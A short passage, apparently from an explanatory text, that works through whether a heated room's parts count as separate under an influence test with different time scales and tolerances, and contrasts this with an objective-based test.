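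Anyone with the same room can check this and see what would change it. The response to a one-unit change after t hours is 1 − e⁻ᵗ units. After one minute it is less than 0.02 units, so the verdict at that time scale would be "separate". The verdict changes at a time scale of a little over six minutes, when the response reaches the tolerance of 0.1 units. With a tolerance of 0.01 units, it would change at about 36 seconds.

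If we use the objective test instead of the influence test, and allow only objectives a designer might have written down beforehand, such as holding 20 degrees without wasting power, the verdict is "separate" on all of these time scales. This verdict comes from a different test, so it doesn't count as a flip. Two people who filed these two reports would still agree about everything in the room.
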